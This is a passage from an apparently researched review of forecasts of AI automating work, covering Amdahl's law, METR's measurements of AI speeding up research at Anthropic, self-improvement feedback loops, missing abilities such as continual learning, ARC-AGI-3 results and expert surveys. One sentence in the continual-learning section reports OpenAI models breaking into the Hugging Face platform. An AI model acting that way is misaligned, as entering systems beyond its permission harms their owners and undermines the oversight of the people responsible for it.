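Even if 80% of the work took no time, the whole job would be only 5 times as fast, because the other 20% would take as long as before.

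| Share of work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that share is 12 times as fast | Speed-up if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.85 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.75 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 10.8 | 100 |

The first row resembles the gap at Anthropic between the 12-fold productivity that staff reported in polls and the roughly twofold pace that METR measured. The comparison is only an illustration, since nobody has measured p at Anthropic.

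Skeptics usually cite Amdahl's law, but the lower rows of the table also support the case for rapid acceleration. Early on, when AI does half the work, making it 24 times as fast rather than 12 raises the overall speedup only from 1.85 to 1.92. Near the end, automating slightly more of the work has a much larger effect. If AI's part takes no time, going from 90% of the work to 99% makes the whole process ten times as fast. A company could therefore see modest gains for years and then very large ones within a few months, as it automates the last steps.

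The law also assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. Researchers who can test ten ideas with the resources one used to require may stop spending days choosing the best one. Replacing slow human judgement with experiments makes the gain larger than the formula implies, but only where experiments require few resources.

### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his eight co-authors tried to measure the whole loop. They calculate its strength as the product of three quantities:

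loop strength = r · e · c

Here e is the proportional increase in research effort from each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is how many index points are gained when the logarithm of the software level rises by 1. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of r, c and e is above 1. They put r at 1 and c at 6.5, so e has to be above 1/6.5, which means each index point must increase research effort by more than about 15%.

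Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. At that time it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the real loop was probably even weaker.

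The next table applies their formula to other productivity gains over the same 16 points. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop strength | Further strengthening needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 7.3-fold |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 3.6-fold |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8-fold |
| 12 times | 17% | 1.01 | none |

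Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the same formula, that corresponds to a productivity gain of only 1.3 to 1.6 times. He and Cunningham's group therefore differ mainly in how much they think AI helps researchers. If METR is right that AI's added help makes Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, the company is at the optimistic end of Naam's range but still well short of the threshold. METR's report also counts against Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration.

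The 12-fold gain from the Slack polls would just reach the threshold if it came from a model 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the employees were rating a newer and stronger model. If that model is 25 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the threshold is a 47-fold gain.

All of these numbers also depend on r. With the tenfold estimate of annual software progress, r is 2.1 instead of 1, and the engineers' fourfold gain gives a loop strength of 1.2, so the calculation can't rule out that the feedback is already strong enough. METR's note on the paper describes the calibration as very loose and a first draft. The calculation is more useful for showing which facts would settle the matter, all of which AI companies could publish: their total research spending, how they divide it between people, experiments and AI agents, and how much computation they use to train each model.

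A feedback loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. As long as companies keep adding people and chips, feedback of strength g eventually multiplies the growth rate of software by 1/(1−g). A g of 0.5 doubles the growth rate, and a g of 0.56 multiplies it by about 2.3. A company can therefore move twice as fast because of AI but slow down again if its budget stops growing. METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic therefore doesn't by itself show that an intelligence explosion has begun.

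Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points probably understates the value of the latest point. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of Claude and human researchers on judgement calls in AI research, which people most often name as the step AI can't do. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

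### Whether AI can remove the bottlenecks

Any argument from a bottleneck assumes that the bottleneck will persist. AI companies have a strong incentive to aim their next models at whatever slows them down most, and if they succeed, p in Amdahl's law rises. Zvi expects this to happen quickly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck in the way. He also points out that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, so at least one informed forecast was too low. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so Zvi's claim that none is clearly in the way is hard to check.

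*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) gives a reason to expect slower progress. It compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. A company that buys the robot gets a quick gain, but adding more robots then helps little. In METR's NanoGPT contest, the agents' gains similarly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Each new model may find improvements that earlier models could not, so continued progress depends on whether models get better faster than they use up the improvements within their reach.

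Computing power is a harder bottleneck, because software can't build chips. AI researchers need to test their ideas, and testing a new training method can take a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and similar work, and only 10% for final training runs. If AI suddenly supplied a thousand times as much research labour, most of it might go unused for lack of chips.

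How much limited compute would slow AI research depends on how easily extra thinking substitutes for experiments. Suppose labour accounts for a third of research costs and compute for the rest, roughly as one estimate for training models found. If the two substitute moderately well (the Cobb–Douglas case in economics), a thousandfold increase in labour with compute fixed raises research output by a factor of 1,000^(1/3), or 10. If they substitute half as easily, the factor is 1/(2/3 + (1/3)/1,000), or only 1.5. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in wages and chip prices to estimate how easily labour and compute substitute for each other, but their results were inconclusive. A good estimate would require AI companies to randomly vary how much labour and compute different teams get, which would be expensive.

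Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also let experiments run on less compute. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given kind. This is a good reply if small experiments are informative. But if researchers must test ideas at close to full scale, and full scale keeps growing, they will use each doubling of efficiency to run larger experiments instead of more of them.

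A study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that better methods helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability would equal T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 would double capability, but raising it from 100 to a million would add nothing until the company got more chips, so even brilliant automated researchers would have to wait for more computing capacity to be built.

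Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected ever larger runs. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have looked for different methods, as university laboratories with small budgets do now. Automated researchers could do the same. Nobody knows how much they would find, because companies with growing budgets have had little reason to look.

Revenue from better AI can also pay for more chips, which gives AI a second, slower way to speed up its own progress. Politics could block this second route. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over three years came to $85 billion.

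### From better AI research to all other work

An explosion in AI research might not spread to other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which determine what AI can do for the rest of the economy. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow ones to improve. Programs can check the results of work on algorithms, so the loop could speed up coding, mathematics and parts of chemistry while AI improves slowly at managing people or negotiating contracts. They think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything.

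A company could automate all its AI research and still be far from automating accountancy, which considerably weakens the case for the short path to general replacement. But the gains might spread. An AI that works only to raise benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn on the job from a few examples, and such a model could learn accountancy the way a trainee does. The short path probably needs at least one discovery of this kind.

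### Weak links in the economy

Amdahl's reasoning also applies to whole economies. Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back everything else weak links. They matter whenever tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the others. For example, a factory with unlimited designs produces nothing if no one installs the machines. If AI made an industry that accounts for 2% of the economy infinitely productive, total output would rise by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%, assuming people need the industry's products in fixed proportion to everything else. In practice, people would buy more of those products as they became cheaper, so the gain would be larger.

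The effect on workers depends on whether they can move to the bottleneck tasks that AI can't do. Suppose AI does 80% of all work at almost no cost, and everyone it displaces moves to the remaining 20%. Output rises fivefold, and since human labour is now the only scarce input, wages can rise about fivefold too. But if only the people who already did that 20% can do it, output doesn't rise at all, those people become very well paid, and everyone else has no work.

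The O-ring model leads to a similar conclusion about quality. Named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, it calculates a product's value by multiplying together the quality of every task involved. If a worker does ten tasks at 90% quality each, the product has 0.9^10, or 35%, of its maximum value. If AI takes over nine of the tasks and does them perfectly, that rises to 90%. Improving the last task from 90% to 95% then adds 5 percentage points, compared with 2 before. The worker can also spend her whole day on that task. The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb use a model of this kind to argue that automating part of a job can raise the pay of the person who does the rest.

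The same multiplication makes firms cautious about unreliable AI. If a person does a task at 95% quality and AI does it at 80%, giving the task to AI cuts the value of the whole product by 16%, which may cost the firm far more than it saves in wages. In that case, firms would leave the task to people for a long time, even if the AI were free.

Both models describe the period before AI can do everything. Once AI can also do the last task as well and as cheaply as a person, the scarcity that raised wages ends, and pay for that task falls towards the cost of running the AI. High and rising pay in a partly automated occupation, such as radiology today, therefore doesn't show that the occupation is safe. If AI could do all cognitive work but not physical work such as roof repair, only physical jobs would still be protected. Plumbers and builders might then be the weak links, with higher wages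 but also many former office workers competing for their jobs.

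## Arguments that current systems lack abilities replacement requires

Several researchers think they know which abilities AI would need to take over the tasks that people still do. Some claim only that today's models lack an ability. That may just delay replacement, since newer models have closed many such gaps. Others claim that present methods can't supply the missing ability. If they are right, further doublings won't be enough without a new idea. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

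### Learning on the job

Training sets a model's internal numbers, called weights, and using the model doesn't change them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, compares today's AI to a brilliant and very well-educated recruit who is always on their first day. *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (Riemer and Peter, University of Sydney, 2026) notes that the OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July were unchanged afterwards and had learned nothing from it.

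A model learns within a session, because the text it can currently read (its context) influences what it does next. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes drafting essays with a model whose suggestions became good only after he had rewritten several paragraphs. When the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about his taste. Written summaries preserve some of this, but he found that a coding agent would undo an improvement because its summary left out the reason for it. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes.

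Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have gone away. He gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032, just outside the five-year period. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also says AI lacks continual learning. In October 2025 he told Patel that AGI was still a decade away but that the problems were tractable.

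In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added that AI companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this is pointless if models will soon learn such things on the job, and that if they won't, AGI isn't imminent. But a company that expects models to learn on the job in three years may still want to sell a model that can use Excel now. Practising many different programs might also teach a model how to pick up new ones.

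Greater ability can partly make up for missing experience when a newcomer can find everything it needs in the files. Even a tenfold gap in speed between specialists and newcomers equals only about a year of AI progress at recent rates. But greater ability doesn't help when only colleagues have the knowledge, or when an employee has to learn by trial and error what a particular client will accept.

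In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi replies that models stuck at roughly their 2025 level could still transform the economy, because firms would reorganise work around what the models can do. He may well be right, but that economy could still employ people to do whatever the models can't learn.

*Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* gives a more direct reply. If a million copies of a model each gathered a week of experience, and the developer trained the next model on all of it a month later, the successor would start with about 19,000 years of experience. Humanity accumulates knowledge in a similar way, with each generation teaching the next. Pooling experience this way could work well for skills that many workplaces share. For knowledge specific to one firm, that firm would have to let the developer train on its records or have its own model.

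Some companies are trying to build models of that kind. According to Jack Clark's newsletter, the start-up Noeri has raised $110 million to build small models that keep learning from one organisation's data. Its founders work on test-time training, in which a model changes its own weights during use, and on self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher and learns from its mistakes. Noeri has released few technical details, so it is better evidence of investors' interest than of a solution. A model whose weights keep changing may also forget older skills, and someone has to keep checking that it is safe.

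### Understanding the physical world

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks developers will not reach human-level AI just by making language models bigger, because text is a poor substitute for seeing the world and acting in it. Transformer uses driving to illustrate the problem. A teenager in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised practice before taking the driving test, whereas the software in Waymo's driverless cars has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's software has had over 130,000 times as much practice on real roads alone.

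That ratio exaggerates the difference, because the teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move. The difference may also matter less to a company than to a scientist, because a company like Waymo pays for the practice once and can copy the result into every car. Slow learning is a much bigger problem when each job is different and the AI has to learn it from a few examples.

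LeCun's alternative is a design called JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture). A JEPA system compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts how that summary will change, whereas a language model predicts words and many video models predict pixels. For a falling cup, it is meant to predict that the cup will land and probably break, but not the exact pattern of light on it. LeCun wants to combine such a "world model" with a system that acts, so that an agent can simulate several actions before choosing one. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion.

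World models have produced modest results so far. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned to move objects it had never seen, but simulating actions in advance still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. Google's Genie 3 generates realistic scenes that an AI agent can explore, though only for a few minutes and with few possible actions. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2. These models need far more data, preferably first-person video of ordinary activities, and start-ups are paying people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry.

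Language models may not need LeCun's design to form a picture of the world. In a 2022 experiment, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without showing it the board or the rules, yet its internal activity came to represent the positions of the pieces. In a later experiment, a model learned to give almost perfect driving directions for New York City, but its internal map was full of impossible routes. A model can therefore predict well even with a bad map, but a bad map makes it more likely to fail when a road is closed.

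LeCun predicted that growth in language models would stop short of human-level intelligence. This hasn't happened so far, but the prediction has no deadline, so continued progress can't refute it yet. Robots' limitations alone wouldn't prevent AI from replacing cognitive work, but some of that work depends on knowing how things look and behave. The crude 3D models AI produced in the Remote Labor Index suggest that it is still weak at understanding this.

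### Slow or disputed feedback

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in News India Times that AI has transformed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting because they offer plenty of data, quick feedback, and clear right and wrong answers. In cancer research, an experiment on living patients can take years. He expects AI's power to grow more slowly because people apply it first where feedback is best, and the remaining problems benefit less from extra intelligence.

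Events in November 2026 fit his account. A mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with Claude. Williams's *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) reports that others have independently verified the proof. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Zvi's *AI #196*, which covers the same week, reported that further proofs were arriving rapidly but that AI remained remarkably bad at writing. No program can settle whether an essay is good, and readers often disagree about that.

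The proof also raises a difficulty for Mukunda's argument. Lean can check whether a step is valid but not whether it is useful, so Claude or the mathematician had to judge which steps were worth trying. If Claude did much of that, training on checkable problems can produce some judgement about uncheckable ones. METR's finding that newer models are better at designing evaluations also suggests this. However, the existence of the proof doesn't show how much the mathematician guided Claude.

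Slow feedback also affects people. Suppose a cancer researcher starts one five-year trial every year. In a 40-year career she will see about 35 results. An AI would wait just as long for each one, so the delay protects her job only if she learns more from 35 results than an AI can. The argument about feedback therefore depends on the one about learning from little experience, because reinforcement learning needs far more than 35 graded attempts. Developers could train a model to predict the results of thousands of past trials, but those records would contain little information about treatments that nobody has tried.

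Mukunda's historical example shows the same limit. The Los Alamos laboratory, where the physicists worked, accounted for only 4% of the atomic bomb project's cost. Most of the money went to plants that produced uranium and plutonium. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence alone can quickly transform the world. But if AI had been able to do the physics, the project would not have needed the physicists, even though the plants would have cost just as much.

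### Reliability on unfamiliar problems

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks do well on problems close to their training examples and fail unpredictably on problems further away. In 2022 he published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He has long recommended neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who did much of the early work on scaling, partly agrees with Marcus's criticism. He told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

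Progress in mathematics and coding since 2022 is very hard to reconcile with the claim that AI had hit a wall, at least in those fields. Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better. OpenAI's agents still fail most of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI code that passed its tests. The Week quotes Marcus's newer evidence, the "Klarna effect", in which employers boast that AI has let them cut staff and then quietly rehire people. Such cases show that some managers overestimated the AI they had bought, but not how common the mistake is or whether the next model would also fall short.

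Where a program can check the answers, unreliable models are much less of a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 50% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, five attempts give it a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, but the user needs a checker to pick out the right answer. In practice, attempts aren't independent. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, so repetition would have raised its success rate from about half to only about two thirds.

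The proof of the Riemann hypothesis used such a checker, which gives Marcus some support, because a neural network working with a program that applies strict logical rules is close to the hybrid he recommends. But developers didn't have to abandon language models to build this system, which weakens the case that reliability requires a very different kind of AI.

### ARC-AGI and the learning of new skills

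François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed a test for the ability that Marcus and Sutskever say is weak. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By this definition, a chess program that needed millions of practice games isn't very intelligent, however well it plays.

His test, ARC-AGI, has had three versions. In the first two, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A typical puzzle takes people about 30 seconds in the first version and five minutes in the second. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), four leading AI companies had begun to report their models' scores on the test by 2025. The report concluded that models reasoned well only about subjects their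 training had covered.

The third version replaced the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. An AI agent has to explore each game, infer its rules and goal, and plan what to do (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). People can solve all of the games, but when the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%.

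The next table combines results from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The harness is the program that connects a model to the games.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | spring | standard | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | spring | standard | 0.43% |
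| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The standard harness lets a model keep notes from one move to the next but discards its other reasoning. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning and condenses older material when the session gets long. OpenAI had complained about this difference in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, replied that a common set-up makes comparisons fair.

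The 62.7% is therefore the right figure to compare with earlier models. The 99.9% is more relevant to whether AI can learn the games at all, because people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Better memory within a session helped far more than longer reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

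This result weakens the claim that language models can't learn new skills. Chollet had called such models a dead end for AGI. In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet recalls that he accused OpenAI of setting back progress towards AGI by five to ten years by drawing money and attention to them. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, GPT-6 Astra is still a language model with further reinforcement learning. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and that it wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. These rules are a simple world model that the agent built during the game.

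ARC-AGI-3 still leaves out much of what an employee has to learn. Its games are small and consistent, respond to every move, and have a clear goal. Developers also had six months to train models on similar games, which may explain some of the rise in scores. Astra's weights don't change while it plays, so unless someone saves its notes, it has to learn the same game again the next day. The result is therefore strong evidence against Chollet's claim of a dead end, but much weaker evidence against Bostrom's argument about a recruit.

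### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Riemer and Peter argue that humans and machines aren't climbing the same ladder because they work so differently. A person has a body, needs and goals, and learns continually by acting. A language model has none of these but has been trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. An employer doesn't need to rank humans and AI on one scale, though, only to find an AI that can do the work. An article in Science described in CHIA's *Beyond the Turing test* similarly proposes asking whether a system's particular strengths and weaknesses suit a given role.

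*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) distinguishes intelligence from capability. A calculator is capable, but nobody calls it intelligent, because it can't find an analogy between two of its functions and adapt one to a new purpose. Physicists did this when they used the inverse-square law to describe gravity, electric forces, sound and light. Krakauer and colleagues describe intelligence as doing "more with less", whereas language models may gain their abilities by accumulating an enormous number of special methods. They consider intelligence in these models unproven but don't rule it out.

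They use a gifted mathematician as their example of someone who isn't just a vast collection of calculators, so the Riemann proof is relevant. Its first version had 17.4 million lines of Lean, which looks like "more with more". Anthropic then used Claude to cut it by 99.6%, to 76,000 lines. The length of a computer-checked proof is only a rough guide to how many ideas it contains, but finding a much shorter proof is closer to what they mean by intelligence. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) challenges the distinction and describes AGI as an "archipelago of experts". Such a collection would be enough for replacement if its experts covered every job, but it would fail at jobs that nobody had foreseen, where analogy would help most.

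Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature, that general intelligence is already here. They reason that no individual person is perfect or can do everything, so a machine shouldn't have to meet either standard to count as intelligent. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains their three tiers of evidence. Models have passed the first, ordinary conversation, and the second, which includes olympiad medals and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. The researchers answer the objection that models make things up by noting that people have false memories too, and the objection that models lack bodies by pointing out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

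*Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) makes a reasonable case that current systems have general intelligence as it defines the term, but it does so by setting aside much of what an employer needs. It treats perfect reliability, instant learning, efficiency and profitability as economic demands, not as parts of intelligence. It also accepts that models don't form independent goals or start work unprompted. A system could therefore meet the paper's definition and still be unable to hold a job. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* reports that Google DeepMind more cautiously rates current systems as "emerging" but not yet "competent" AGI.

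*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts tests that psychologists use on people and scores ten abilities separately, for 10 points each, instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Marcus is among the 33 authors, as are several people who expect much faster progress than he does.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
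|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points in 29 months. At that rate it would reach 100 in early 2029, but this is a poor forecast because progress was uneven. The largest gains were in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, while three abilities didn't improve at all. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, the same weakness Bostrom complained about. Scores for models from late 2026 would show whether that has changed, but in August the definition's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

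Adding up the scores can also hide a serious weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires every ability to be at least adequate, since a person with an extreme deficit in one usually can't function normally. GPT-5's 57% becomes 0% if the ten scores are combined using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the tenth root. Zero may be more accurate for a job that depends on remembering clients from one month to the next, but even 57% is too low for a job that consists of separate questions with all the facts supplied. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation, because it leaves out the specialised know-how that employers pay for.

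## Expert surveys, forecasts and their track record

Estimating a date for general replacement requires judgement about how to weigh the trends and the missing abilities, because neither gives a date. Many researchers and forecasters have made such estimates, and their latest median dates range from 2027 to 2098. Much of that range arises because they are forecasting different events.

### What AI researchers expect

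AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the project's fourth survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and after removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Together, these responses put the 50% chance at 2042.

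Survey respondents also estimated when all occupations will be fully automatable, and they gave much later dates. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the previous survey, which had 2,778 respondents. For both questions, the table gives the year by which the forecast probability reaches 50%.

| Survey | Every task | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
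| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

If an occupation is just a collection of tasks, the date for occupations can't be later than the date for tasks, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every occupation. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap either, since both questions are about what machines will be able to do. The 2047 date comes from the answers of 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents, so different people may have answered the two questions, but that is unlikely to explain a 69-year gap.

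AI Impacts says the reason for the gap is unclear but that the wording may contribute. Respondents may think of ordinary tasks when they read "every task" but of the hardest jobs, such as judge or nurse, when they read "all occupations." Some may also think a job involves more than its tasks. Either way, many researchers don't seem to have a settled view for a survey to measure.

Quoting 2042 or 2098 alone is therefore misleading. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the questions and reporting two points on the curve instead of one. The data then available gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

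The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those two points gives 18% for 2031. But the respondents gave only a 10% chance that machines would do all occupations by 2037.

The newest answers are also nearly two years old. When researchers answered, METR had not yet measured a 50% time horizon of one hour. By May 2026, the longest it had measured was at least 16 hours. In the 2016 survey, researchers expected AI to be able to do every task by 2061, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that researchers have reacted too slowly.

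But the forecasts have not always moved earlier. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report a 2012–2013 survey with a median between 2040 and 2050, about the same as the newest forecast. They asked about machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person, which is an easier test.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers given in April and May 2026 by a panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier questions. Most of the superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). They stayed accurate over several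 years, but those questions were about geopolitics and resolved much sooner than a question about 2050 will.

To count as AGI under the institute's definition, a system has to beat 90th-percentile professionals on only 90% of each occupation's useful non-physical tasks, and it can cost up to five times as much as human labour. If a system only just met that definition, firms would still have some tasks for people, and would have good reason to prefer people for many others because they would be cheaper.

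The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do agree, the median year for that agreement is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 median leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. This is approximate because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

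Questions about what a panel will agree on are easy to misreport. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, then had to correct this. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say the "rapid" scenario had come closest to what happened. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

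The experts' forecasts of METR's time horizons look too cautious. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2030. To match these forecasts, the horizon would have to double about every seven months until the end of 2026, then about every three years. Either the experts expected a very sharp slowdown, or they did not check whether their two forecasts were consistent.

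On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview (Naam gives 4 hours). AI had nearly reached the year-end forecast with more than seven months left. The horizon would reach 8 hours around October 2026 if it kept doubling every four months, or in early 2027 if it doubled every seven. The median superforecaster said 2028, which is closer to the trend, and the median member of the public said 2037.

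The panel's general view of AI has changed little. Experts who answered twice, nine months apart, raised their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9.

### Whether current methods are enough

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel report that included a survey about methods rather than dates. Of 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Approaches have changed since the survey, as developers now use far more reinforcement learning.

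In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. The survey defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% thought a breakthrough is needed, 19.4% thought current methods are enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought a breakthrough is necessary for superintelligence, which would far surpass the best experts.

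The fall from 76% to 52% doesn't establish that opinion has shifted, because the surveys differed in wording and sample, and a sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. But the Cybernews answers show that some people who think AGI needs a breakthrough don't think it is far off. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already exists and another 43.7% expected it within five years, 66% in all. Because that 66% and the 52.4% who said AGI needs a breakthrough add up to more than 100%, at least 18% must be in both groups. Most of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon.

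### Forecasts from late 2026

Several forecasters changed their predicted dates because of METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project interpret it to mean that AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%.

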